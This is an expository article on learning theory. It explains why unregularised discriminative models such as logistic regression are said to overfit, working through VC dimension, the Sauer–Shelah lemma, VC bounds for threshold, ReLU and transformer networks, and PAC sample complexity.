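# Why unregularised discriminative models overfit: VC dimension, sample complexity and regularisation

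## The models in question and the argument that they overfit

In supervised machine learning, a computer fits a model to examples that come with their correct answers, called labels, and people then use the model to predict the labels of new examples. The inputs might be the words of an email or the measurements in a medical record. In the simplest case, the label is one of two values, such as spam or not spam. A model overfits when it matches peculiarities of the examples used for fitting that new examples do not share, and so predicts worse than it could have.

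Learning theory has a standard argument about when to expect this failure. More input features usually mean more adjustable parameters, which tend to raise a quantity called the VC dimension, and a model with a higher VC dimension needs more training examples. The conclusion is that a model fitted only to do well on its training examples will usually overfit unless those examples greatly outnumber the features, and that preventing this requires an additional measure, most often a penalty on large parameters. Many large neural networks have more parameters than training examples and still predict well, which has made the argument harder to accept without qualification.

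### Discriminative models and logistic regression

A discriminative model describes the label given the input, p(y|x), or maps inputs straight to labels, without modelling how the inputs arise. A generative model describes inputs and labels together, p(x, y), and uses Bayes' rule to predict the label. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik defended the discriminative approach by arguing that one should solve the classification problem directly rather than solve a more general problem first. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) quotes his remark as the prevailing view of the time.

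Logistic regression is the simplest discriminative model in wide use. A common way to apply a large pretrained network to a new task is to freeze the network and fit a linear classifier to its features. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes logistic regression as the default choice for this classifier.

Suppose there are m training examples, each a list of n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the features, with a label y that is 0 or 1. The model has one parameter, or weight, for each feature. Multiplying every feature by its weight and adding up gives a score, θᵀx = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ, and a fixed curve turns the score into a probability:

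p(y = 1 | x; θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θᵀx))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. If the model predicts label 1 whenever the probability is at least 0.5, the boundary between the two predictions is a line when there are two features and a hyperplane when there are more. The last feature is usually set to 1 in every example so that its weight acts as an intercept. The number of parameters, W, is then n.

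Fitting the model requires a measure of how badly a given θ does. The log loss on one example is −log p(y | x; θ), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that gave the correct label a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.105. At 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ that makes the observed labels most probable:

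maximise over θ: Σᵢ log p(y⁽ⁱ⁾ | x⁽ⁱ⁾; θ)

This is the same as minimising the average log loss on the training examples. Nothing else enters the objective, which is what "unregularised" means. The regularised version subtracts a penalty:

maximise over θ: Σᵢ log p(y⁽ⁱ⁾ | x⁽ⁱ⁾; θ) − λR(θ)

Here R(θ) is the sum of the squared weights (the L2 penalty) or the sum of their absolute values (the L1 penalty), and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ = 0 gives the unregularised fit. One can also maximise the likelihood subject to R(θ) ≤ B. The two forms are equivalent in that every solution for some λ is also the solution for some B.

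The goal is often a low misclassification error, the share of examples that the model gets wrong. The average log loss limits this error. When the model makes a mistake, it has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, which means a log loss of at least 0.693 on that example, so a model with an average log loss of 0.2 can be wrong on at most 29% of examples. A low error does not guarantee a low log loss, since a model that gives every correct label a probability of 0.51 makes no mistakes but has a log loss of 0.67.

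### One relevant feature among a thousand

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) illustrates the danger of overfitting with a small artificial problem. It has 100 labelled examples and up to 1,000 features, all drawn from a normal distribution. The labels come from a logistic model with θ₁ = 10 and every other weight equal to zero, so only the first feature is relevant, but the fitting procedure does not use this information. Ng held back 30% of the data to choose the strength of the penalty, which left 70 examples for fitting the weights, and averaged the results over at least 100 independent repetitions.

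The labels are partly random. When x₁ = 0.1, the score is 1, which gives a 73% chance that the label is 1. When x₁ = 0.5, the chance is above 99%. If each feature has mean zero and variance one, even a classifier using the true weights would misclassify about 5.5% of new examples, nearly all of them with x₁ close to zero. Since guessing would misclassify 50%, a fitted model with an error rate near 5.5% is close to the best possible, while one with an error rate near 50% has learned almost nothing.

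The problem would be easy without the 999 irrelevant features, since a single threshold on the relevant feature solves it. None of the 999 is related to the label in the whole population. In a sample of 100, however, each has a little under a one in twenty chance of correlating with the label more strongly than 0.2 in either direction, so we should expect about 45 such features. Their correlations exist in the sample but are useless for prediction, and a procedure that uses only training error cannot distinguish these features from the relevant one.

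### What counts as overfitting

Training error is a model's average error on the examples used to fit it. Test error is its expected error on a new example from the same source, which practitioners estimate using held-out examples. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Both errors can be measured as log loss or as misclassification rate.

A fit to Ng's problem that got all its training examples right and 30% of new examples wrong would have a gap of 30 percentage points between its training error and its error on new examples. It would clearly be overfitted, because a fit that used the first feature alone would have an error close to 5.5% on new examples. Judging overfitting requires this kind of comparison with another available fit. The statistician Douglas Hawkins, quoted in KDnuggets' *Understanding overfitting* (2017), wrote that overfitting "is not an absolute but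 involves a comparison". Hawkins compared complexity, and counted a model as overfitted if a simpler one fits equally well. Error on new examples is a better yardstick here, because complexity has no single agreed measure and the argument about VC dimension questions the usual stand-in, the number of parameters.

Teaching materials often use a shorter definition. In lecture slides from the University of Chicago, an overfitted model "achieves low training error, but high test error". This is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't specify how high the test error must be. If the labels are very noisy, a test error of 30% might be the best achievable. A gap between training and test error also doesn't prove overfitting by itself. On Ng's problem, a model with no training errors and a test error of 6% has a gap of six points but almost no room for improvement.

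Underfitting and label noise are easy to confuse with overfitting. An underfitted model misses a pattern that is there. For example, a model of Ng's data with an intercept and no features would be wrong about half the time on both old and new examples. Label noise accounts for the 5.5% error that no model can remove. According to the blog post *over and underfitting* (2016), an overfitted model "predicts" noise, an underfitted one treats part of the pattern as noise, and the amount of noise does not depend on how much accuracy the modeller wants. Someone who calls a model underfitted merely because it missed a target may well go on to overfit.

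The last is a change in the inputs. Suppose that after the model is fitted, a faulty instrument starts to report x₁ one unit too high. Even a model with the true weights would then misclassify about a third of new cases. Neither collecting more data from before the fault nor adding a penalty would help. The classical theory excludes this problem by assuming that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

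### The argument in four premises

Ng opens the 2004 paper with a compact version of the standard argument. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. For discriminative models fitted by minimising training error without regularisation, the number of examples needed to learn well (the sample complexity) grows linearly with the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the model class can label in every possible way.
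2. For most models, d grows about linearly with the number of parameters W.
3. W typically grows at least linearly with the number of input features n.
4. Keeping the fitted parameters small prevents the overfitting that otherwise follows when m is not large relative to n.

The running example has 1,000 features, so the model has 1,000 weights and a VC dimension of about 1,000. It therefore needs some multiple of 1,000 training examples, but it has 100. The premises do not determine the multiple, because linear growth means only that doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

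Ng states the first three premises as background, without arguing for them, and credits Vapnik for the link between parameters and VC dimension. Three years earlier, Ng and Jordan were more cautious. They called it "folk wisdom" that the number of examples needed is roughly linear in the number of free parameters, put "many" in quotation marks when they said which models this covered, and allowed that the VC dimension d might grow as a low-order polynomial in the number of parameters W. If d grew with the square of W, a model with 1,000 parameters could have a VC dimension near a million.

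The first premise is limited to discriminative models because generative ones can need fewer examples. Ng and Jordan compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that estimates separately, for each feature, how its values are distributed within each class. With n binary features, this means estimating about 2n frequencies, and the number of examples needed to estimate them all to within a fixed tolerance grows only with the logarithm of n. Under further conditions, the classifier's error approaches its limit equally fast, though that limit may be higher than logistic regression's. One sufficient condition is that a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the label. Ng's problem, with one relevant feature in a thousand, does not satisfy this condition, so using a generative model is not a general way to avoid overfitting.

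The first premise also differs from ordinary practice. Ng and Jordan's formal analysis concerns a learner that minimises the number of training mistakes, whereas people fit logistic regression by minimising log loss, which is much easier to optimise. Zheng and colleagues narrowed this gap by proving that a number of examples linear in n suffices for logistic regression fitted with log loss. However, their proof covers linear classifiers whose weights stay below a fixed bound, so it does not cover the completely unrestricted model.

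The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from the first three premises to actual overfitting. Sample complexity results cover the worst case. They give a number of examples that is enough for any distribution, and they show that some distribution requires a number of that order. A model fitted to fewer examples from a particular distribution will therefore not necessarily overfit. Ng writes only that a remedy is "usually" needed, which is consistent with this.

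The fourth premise could fail even if the other three were true. Ng mentions regularisation as one example of a "special mechanism", so there may be others, and whether small parameters prevent overfitting may depend on what "small" means and on how many features matter. The third premise also has exceptions. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it need not gain filter weights when the image gets larger. The sections below test each premise separately.

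### The question Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked

VC dimension is named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who began working together in 1962 at what is now the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. According to *Alexey Chervonenkis’s Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015), Vapnik was a new doctoral student and Chervonenkis an engineer hired a few months before. Their laboratory worked on pattern recognition, and they wanted to know when success on a sample justifies confidence about new cases.

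If a rule is fixed before the sample is drawn, Bernoulli's law of large numbers implies that its error rate on a large sample will probably be close to its true error rate. But a learning algorithm picks its rule after looking at the sample. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time has about one chance in 38,000 of classifying 100 random examples correctly. Among a million such rules, about 27 can be expected to get a perfect score, and an algorithm that searches for the lowest training error will find one of them.

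Some distinguished colleagues disagreed that this needed correction. In the summer of 1965 Yakov Khurgin, a Moscow professor, argued that a probabilistic statement true of every rule must also be true of the rule the algorithm chose. Chervonenkis replied that searching for the best rule is like walking into a venereal clinic in Moscow, where the chance of meeting a person with syphilis is much greater than the tiny chance of meeting one at random in the city.

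At that point the pair could give guarantees only for a finite list of rules, but there are infinitely many linear classifiers because their weights vary continuously. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, asked more generally under what conditions the frequencies of all events in a class approach their probabilities together, so that even the largest discrepancy shrinks towards zero, and how large a sample this takes. In learning, each event is a mistake by one of the rules. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, points out that in their three-page announcement of 1968 they had already called such a uniform law necessary for constructing learning algorithms.

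Their solution, worked out in 1966, replaced the number of rules with the number of ways the rules can label a finite sample. That number can be small even when the class is infinite. For example, rules that assign label 1 to every number above a threshold can label 100 distinct numbers in only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible ways.

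## VC dimension and how it grows with the number of parameters

### Counting labellings

The count of 101 labellings is a value of what Vapnik and Chervonenkis called the growth function. Take a model class, meaning every classifier that one can obtain by changing a model's parameters, and apply it to m points. Each classifier assigns 0 or 1 to every point and so produces one labelling, a list of m zeros and ones. Different classifiers often produce the same list. The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of distinct lists that the class can produce on any m points:

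Π(m) = max over x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵐ⁾ of |{(h(x⁽¹⁾), …, h(x⁽ᵐ⁾)) : h in the class}|

A set of m points has only 2ᵐ possible labellings, so Π(m) cannot exceed 2ᵐ. If the class produces all of them for a particular set, it shatters that set. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or equivalently the largest m for which Π(m) = 2ᵐ. A class that shatters sets of every size has infinite VC dimension.

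To prove that d = 3, we must find one set of three points that the class shatters and show that it shatters no set of four. We can choose where to place the three points, but the class must be able to produce every labelling of them.

When a class shatters a set of points, the labels of some of them are no guide to the labels of the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) put the idea this way in *Understanding Machine Learning*: "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." Suppose a class shatters 200 points and a learner sees the labels of 100 of them. For every possible labelling of the other 100, the class contains a classifier that produces it and also fits the labels the learner has seen.

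Three small classes show how the definition works.

Thresholds on a line assign label 1 to every number above some cut-off. They shatter any single point, since the cut-off can go below it or above it. They shatter no pair a < b, because a threshold that gives a the label 1 must also give b the label 1. Their VC dimension d is therefore 1.

An interval classifier assigns label 1 to the numbers between its two end points. Given two points, an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither, which produces all four possible labellings. With three points, no interval can cover the outer two without also covering the middle one, so the VC dimension d of intervals is 2.

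A line in the plane assigns label 1 to points on one side and 0 to points on the other. If three points form a triangle, a line can cut off any one corner or leave all three on the same side, and either side can have label 1, so all eight labellings are possible. If the three points lie on a common line, only six are possible, because no line separates the middle point from the outer two (Georgia Tech lecture notes, 2020). This doesn't lower the VC dimension, since only one set of three points needs to allow all eight labellings. No set of four points allows all sixteen. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from the corners. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line puts one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other. The VC dimension d of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

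The table gives the growth function of each class.

| m | Thresholds | Intervals | Lines in the plane | All labellings, 2ᵐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 92 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 | 9,902 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Each column keeps pace with 2ᵐ up to m = d and then falls behind very quickly.

### Linear classifiers in n dimensions

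The pattern for lines extends to any number of features. A linear classifier computes the score wᵀx + b and assigns label 1 when the score is at least zero. With n features and an intercept b, the VC dimension of this class is n + 1. (If one counts a constant feature among the n in place of a separate intercept, as in the description of logistic regression above, the VC dimension is n. Either way it equals the number of weights.)

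The lower bound requires one set of n + 1 points that the class shatters. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, uses the origin and the n unit vectors e₁, …, eₙ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Let the desired labels be y₀, y₁, …, yₙ, each +1 or −1, and set wᵢ = yᵢ and b = y₀/2. The score at the origin is y₀/2, which has the same sign as y₀. The score at eᵢ is yᵢ + y₀/2, which has the same sign as yᵢ because y₀/2 is only half as large in magnitude. This holds for every choice of labels, so the class shatters the set.

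To prove the upper bound, we must show that no set of n + 2 points can be shattered. We use Radon's theorem: any n + 2 points in n dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. The convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. *On Complexity, Sampling, and ε-Nets and ε-Samples* (Har-Peled, 2022) gives a short proof.

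1. Append a 1 to each of the points p₁, …, pₙ₊₂. This gives n + 2 vectors in a space of n + 1 dimensions, so they are linearly dependent. There are numbers β₁, …, βₙ₊₂, not all zero, such that Σβᵢpᵢ = 0 and, from the appended coordinate, Σβᵢ = 0.
2. Because the βᵢ add up to zero without all being zero, some are positive and some negative. Put the points with positive βᵢ in group C and the rest in group D, and let μ be the sum of the positive ones.
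3. Move the terms for D to the other side and divide by μ. The result is Σ_C (βᵢ/μ)pᵢ = Σ_D (−βᵢ/μ)pᵢ. Both sides are weighted averages, so this common point, v, lies in both convex hulls.

For the corners of a square, (0,0), (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), the numbers 1, 1, −1, −1 satisfy both conditions. The groups are the two diagonals, and v is the centre. For the triangle (0,0), (3,0), (0,3) with the point (1,1) inside it, the numbers are ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and −1, and v is the inner point. These are the two cases in the plane where no line could separate the two groups.

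Now suppose a linear classifier assigned label 1 to every point of C and 0 to every point of D. The score at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. Since v is a weighted average of the points of C and also of the points of D, its score would have to be both at least zero and below zero, which is impossible. So there is always a labelling of the n + 2 points that the class cannot produce, and d = n + 1.

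Logistic regression with a cut-off at probability 0.5 is exactly this class. Ng's artificial problem has 1,000 weights and 70 examples for fitting them. The 70 points are linearly independent with probability 1, so the model can produce all 2⁷⁰ labellings of them.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The sharp drop in the table after m = d is a general fact. The Sauer–Shelah lemma states that if a class has VC dimension d, then for every m

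Π(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d),

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of m. For m ≥ d the sum is at most (em/d)ᵈ, where e ≈ 2.718, so the growth function is at most a polynomial of degree d.

For d = 3 and m = 100, the bound is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 labellings, out of 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰. If fair coin tosses determined the 100 labels, the probability that some classifier in the class would fit them all would be at most about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵. Going from 100 points to 200 multiplies the number of possible labellings by 2¹⁰⁰ but the bound by only about 8. The simpler form (em/d)ᵈ gives a looser bound of about 744,000 for 100 points, which is still tiny compared with 2¹⁰⁰. For thresholds and intervals, the lemma's sum equals the growth function. For lines in the plane, the sum overestimates it, since 100 points allow at most 9,902 labellings.

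Sutherland's proof uses Pajor's stronger result that, on any finite set S of m points, the number of labellings a class produces is at most the number of subsets of S it shatters, counting the empty set. For example, thresholds produce three labellings on two points a and b, and they shatter three subsets (the empty set, {a} and {b}). A class of VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d points, and S has C(m,0) + … + C(m,d) subsets of at most that size, so the lemma follows.

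Pajor's statement follows by induction on the number of labellings. If the class produces only one labelling, the statement holds because the class shatters the empty set. Otherwise, there is a point x in S on which the classifiers disagree, and we can split the class into those that assign 1 to x and those that assign 0. The two halves have no labellings in common, so the number of labellings the full class produces is the sum of the numbers for each half. By induction, each half shatters at least as many subsets as it produces labellings. If both halves shatter some subset T, adding their totals counts T twice. But the full class then also shatters T together with x, since it can label T freely whichever label x has. Neither half shatters this larger subset, because each half gives x only one label. The full class therefore shatters at least as many subsets as the two halves' totals combined,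 which is at least the number of labellings it produces.

Several people found the lemma independently. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, Sauer proved it to solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős; Shelah and Perles proved it for use in mathematical logic; and Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved it for use in statistical learning.

A growth function either equals 2ᵐ for every m or eventually grows no faster than a polynomial in m. This is why a single number, the VC dimension d, can govern how many training examples a learner needs.

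### Models that are linear in their parameters

The second premise of the standard argument is that, for most models, the VC dimension d grows about linearly with the number of parameters W. The two numbers are equal in the small examples: one for thresholds, two for intervals, and three for lines in the plane (although one of a line's three weights is redundant, since doubling all three leaves the line unchanged). Axis-aligned rectangles have four parameters and VC dimension 4 in the plane, and 2n parameters and VC dimension 2n in n dimensions.

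Behind the linear case is a theorem about a much wider family. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input,

f(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θ_W φ_W(x),

and that none of the functions φᵢ is a combination of the others. Then d = W exactly. The reason is that x affects the score only through the W numbers φ₁(x), …, φ_W(x), so the model is a linear classifier without a separate intercept in a space of W dimensions. The functions themselves can be as curved as one likes. Polynomials of degree p in a single variable, for instance, have p + 1 coefficients and VC dimension p + 1.

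In this family d equals W, but W can grow much faster than the number of input features, n. A quadratic classifier of 1,000 features has a coefficient for the constant, one for each feature, one for each square and one for each product of two different features, so its parameter count and VC dimension are both 501,501. Here W grows with the square of n, which satisfies the third premise, that W grows at least linearly with n.

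### Threshold and ReLU networks

A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called a bias, applies a fixed function called the activation, and passes the result to units in later layers. The weights of one layer therefore multiply those of the next. How much this adds to the VC dimension depends on the activation.

A threshold activation outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Networks with this activation have a VC dimension of at most order W log W, where W is the number of parameters, and some networks reach that order. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) credits the upper bound to Cover (1968) and to Baum and Haussler (1989), and the matching lower bound to Maass (1994).

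The upper bound follows directly from the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Each unit is a linear classifier of the values it receives. Once the earlier units' outputs on the m inputs are fixed, a unit with Wᵤ weights can produce at most (em/Wᵤ)^Wᵤ labellings. Multiplying over all U units gives at most (emU/W)^W labellings for the whole network. If the network shatters m points, then 2ᵐ ≤ (emU/W)^W, so m ≤ W log₂(emU/W). With 1,000 units, m is at most about 15 times W, so the logarithm is a real but mild departure from growth in proportion to W.

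Most modern networks use smoother activations, and the best-studied is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). For these networks depth matters too. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the largest VC dimension among ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers lies between two expressions:

c · WL log(W/L) ≤ d ≤ C · WL log W

Here c and C are constants that do not depend on the network. Unless L is nearly as large as W, the two sides are of the same order. So spreading a fixed number of parameters over ten times as many layers can make the VC dimension about ten times as large.

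The lower bound uses a technique called bit extraction. Each input specifies one cell in a grid of R rows and k columns by marking its row and column, and the network has to output whatever label that cell has been given. The construction stores each row of labels in one weight, as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The labels 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0.1011 in binary, which is 0.6875. The first layer selects the weight for the right row, and later layers read off its digits. Since 0.6875 is at least one half, the first digit is 1. Subtracting one half and doubling gives 0.375, so the second digit is 0. Doubling again gives 0.75, so the third digit is 1, and so on.

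The network can store about W rows, and L layers can read about L digits, so it shatters on the order of WL cells. This result has been known since 1998. Bartlett and colleagues gained the logarithmic factor by reading r digits at once in a block of five layers, which requires about 2ʳ small subnetworks working in parallel. With a million parameters per layer, r can be about 10. They also proved that bit extraction cannot improve on this by more than a constant factor.

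The construction depends on exact arithmetic with extreme weights. It uses weights of around 2¹⁰² to distinguish two numbers that differ only in the hundredth binary digit. It proves that some setting of the weights produces each labelling, which is all the definition of VC dimension requires, but it does not show whether training would find such a setting.

Bartlett and colleagues prove the upper bound by counting sign patterns of polynomials. They fix m inputs and let the W parameters vary. As long as no ReLU switches between its zero part and its linear part on any of the inputs, the network's output on each input is a polynomial in the parameters, of degree at most L. The label is the sign of that polynomial, so counting the possible labellings of the m inputs means counting the combinations of signs the polynomials can take.

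In one variable, m polynomials of degree D, none of them zero everywhere, have at most mD roots in total. The roots cut the line into at most mD + 1 intervals, and no polynomial changes sign within an interval. With W variables, where W ≤ m, the corresponding result allows at most 2(2emD/W)^W sign combinations. The proof applies this result layer by layer. At each layer it divides the parameter space into regions within which the input to every ReLU so far keeps the same sign, and it subdivides those regions at the next layer. Multiplying the counts and comparing the product with 2ᵐ gives the bound.

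The same argument explains why depth matters for ReLU units and hardly at all for threshold units. Within one region, a threshold unit's output on a given input is fixed at 0 or 1, so the next layer's polynomials involve only that layer's own parameters. A ReLU unit's output still varies with all the parameters before it, so those parameters enter the count again at every later layer, and parameters near the input enter most often. The bound is therefore much lower for a ReLU network with most of its parameters near the output than for one of equal size with most of them near the input.

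For example, a network with 333 inputs, nine hidden layers of 333 ReLU units each, and one output has 1,001,332 parameters. The explicit form of the upper bound on its VC dimension gives about 128 million, or 128 times W. The true VC dimension could be well below this.

Ng and Jordan were right to allow for growth faster than linear. If the number of layers L increases in proportion to the number of parameters W, so that each layer has only a handful of parameters, the largest VC dimension is of order W². Networks used in practice have far more parameters per layer. The VC dimension grows considerably faster with sigmoid activations, which use the same S-shaped curve as logistic regression, than with ReLU.

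### Transformers

For a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the VC dimension may also depend on the length of the input. A transformer reads a sequence of T tokens (words or pieces of words) and applies the same parameters at every position, so W does not depend on T. Its attention layers move information between positions. At each position, a layer computes a score for every position it can draw on, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average.

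Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, showed that a transformer's VC dimension d grows only slightly with input length. For transformers that give a yes-or-no answer, with depth L, W parameters and inputs of T tokens, they proved that d is at most of order LW log(TW), and that some transformers reach order LW log(TW/L). For a billion parameters, going from a thousand tokens to a million raises log₂(TW) from about 40 to about 50, which raises the upper bound by about a quarter.

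The upper bound extends the counting of sign patterns. Comparing the scores of every pair of positions is enough to determine where each position attends, and each comparison is again the sign of a polynomial in the parameters. There are about T³ comparisons per attention head per sequence, one for each attending position and each pair of scores. Taking the logarithm of the count turns T³ into 3 log T.

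For the lower bound, Yang and colleagues use the input as a lookup table. A context of 1,025 positions has room for all 1,024 lists of 10 binary labels, one list per position. A parameter only needs to store the address of the right list, and one step of attention retrieves all 10 labels. Storing L addresses in each of about W parameters, and following one address per layer, gives the LW log T term. The construction requires inputs with this very unusual structure. The VC dimension depends on the inputs that are easiest to shatter, which may be nothing like ordinary text.

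The result holds for hard attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions. Real language models mostly use softmax attention, which takes the exponential of each score and gives every available position some weight. Exponentials are not polynomials, so the counting argument does not apply. Yang and colleagues also assume exact real arithmetic and leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include. For softmax attention, the best bound they knew of was polynomial in T rather than logarithmic.

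Three months later, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, gave a specific polynomial bound for softmax transformers with many layers, layer normalisation, and real-valued inputs and parameters. For any fixed architecture of this kind, the VC dimension on inputs of length T is at most of order T⁴. The fourth power arises because attention involves about T² exponentials, one for each pair of positions, and the theorem they use to count regions has an exponent that grows with the square of the number of exponentials.

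They also constructed a transformer whose VC dimension is at least of order T. With a suitable position encoding, it can compute any function that depends only on the number of ones in a string of T bits. It therefore shatters a set of T + 1 strings, one for each number of ones from 0 to T. This is far more than the log T of hard attention. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the position encoding changes with the function here and stays fixed in Yang and colleagues' setting.

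For softmax transformers in exact arithmetic, the dependence on length is therefore between T and T⁴. For an input of a thousand tokens, these bounds differ by a factor of a billion, ignoring constants. The T⁴ result does not specify how the constants depend on the architecture, so it gives no rate in W with which to test the second premise.

### One parameter with infinite VC dimension, and millions with little

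Outside the families above, the parameter count can be far below or far above the VC dimension. The standard example of the first case is the classifier that outputs the sign of sin(ωx), where x is a single number, which has infinite VC dimension even though ω is its only parameter.

MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives an explicit recipe. Take the points xᵢ = 2π · 10⁻ⁱ for i = 1, …, m, choose any labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and set

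ω = ½(1 + the sum of 10ⁱ over all i with yᵢ = −1).

Suppose three points have labels −1, +1 and −1. Then ω = ½(1 + 10 + 1,000) = 505.5. At the first point, ωx₁ = 101.1π, which is 1.1π after removing full turns, so the sine is negative. At the second, ωx₂ = 10.11π, which reduces to 0.11π, so the sine is positive. At the third, ωx₃ = 1.011π, so the sine is negative. The signs match all three labels, and the same construction works for any m and any labels.

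As in bit extraction, one number contains the entire list of labels, here in its decimal digits. A hundred labels can require an ω of around 10¹⁰⁰. Although the class has infinite VC dimension, it cannot produce every labelling of every set of points. For example, no ω gives the evenly spaced points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels +, +, −, +. The first three labels force ω to lie between π/3 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π, and sin(4ω) is then negative.

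The parameter count can also be much higher than the VC dimension, as in a deep linear network, which has no activation functions. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a bias, and several such layers in a row are equivalent to one. The network can therefore produce only linear classifiers, whatever its depth, and its VC dimension with n inputs is n + 1. With 1,000 inputs, nine hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output, it has 9,010,001 parameters and a VC dimension of 1,001.

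Hosking, Pednault and Sudan (1997), as quoted in teaching notes from the University at Buffalo, wrote that some models have billions of parameters but a small VC dimension. Deep linear networks are an easily built example. ReLU networks have some of the same redundancy, since doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. But this rescaling makes only one parameter per unit redundant, a small share of the total in a wide network.

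### When the parameter count is a fair proxy

The most extreme gaps above d = W rely on parameters with unlimited digits, and computers do not provide them. If a computer stores each parameter in k bits, then W parameters have at most 2^(kW) settings, and the class contains at most 2^(kW) different classifiers. Shattering m points takes 2ᵐ of them. It follows that

d ≤ kW.

This is a special case of a rule that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give. For any finite class, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers.

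With a 32-bit ω, the sine classifier has a VC dimension of at most 32. With 32-bit parameters, the ReLU network with about a million parameters has a VC dimension of at most 32 million, well under the 128 million that the formula for exact arithmetic allows. A transformer with a billion 16-bit parameters has a VC dimension of at most 16 billion for any input length and either kind of attention. These limits are consistent with the lower bounds for transformers, because the constructions behind those bounds need more bits per parameter. In the hard-attention construction, for instance, a parameter that holds 24 addresses in a context of about a thousand tokens needs more than 250 bits.

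In practice, the VC dimension of any model is at most W times the number of bits per parameter. How well W alone estimates it depends on the kind of model. W is exact for logistic regression and any other weighted sum of fixed, independent functions. It is also reasonable for comparing threshold networks of different sizes, or ReLU networks of the same depth but different widths, because the theoretical rates exceed linear growth by only a logarithmic factor.

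The number of parameters, W, is a poor guide to VC dimension when depth changes and W does not, and it can be useless when many parameters are redundant, as in the deep linear network. For a softmax transformer, known results give an upper bound on the VC dimension but not how close a given model comes to it. Experiments showing that large networks can fit even random labels are more direct evidence of their high capacity.

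The second premise therefore holds for logistic regression, the model in Ng's argument. For large networks, it is better read as a rough upper limit on d, because adding parameters raises that limit without always raising d.

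## How many training examples are needed

The first premise of the standard argument is that the number of examples needed grows linearly with the VC dimension d. Proven upper and lower bounds support this and agree up to a logarithmic factor.

### What a guarantee promises

The usual definition of "enough examples" comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A target classifier from a known class labels inputs drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The learner sees m labelled examples and returns a classifier, which is approximately correct if its error on new examples is at most ε. The learner must achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines the sample complexity as the smallest m for which some algorithm can do this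 for every distribution and every target in the class.

Both tolerances are necessary. An unlucky sample could consist of m copies of the same example, so no algorithm succeeds with certainty. Some inputs may also be so rare that the sample contains none of them, so no algorithm can guarantee zero error.

### From one classifier to infinitely many

If we choose a classifier before drawing the sample, and its true error is more than ε, the probability that it labels all m independent examples correctly is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm).

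Now take a class of N classifiers. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound. So the chance that any classifier with error above ε gets every training example right is at most N exp(−εm). This is no more than δ when

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a million classifiers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 169 examples are enough. Doubling the number of classifiers raises this by only seven examples. The learner can return any classifier that makes no training mistakes, because the bound covers all of them at once.

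For some useful classes, this count is enough. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, applies it to conjunctions, which are rules such as "feature 3 is present and feature 7 is absent". A conjunction can require each of n yes-or-no features to be present or absent, or ignore it, so there are 3ⁿ such rules. With 1,000 features, about 11,000 examples suffice. The count also covers linear classifiers on a computer. With 1,001 weights of 32 bits each, there are at most 2^32,032 such classifiers, and the formula gives about 222,000 examples. But extra digits in the weights raise this number even when they hardly affect any prediction, and the formula gives no answer for weights of unlimited precision.

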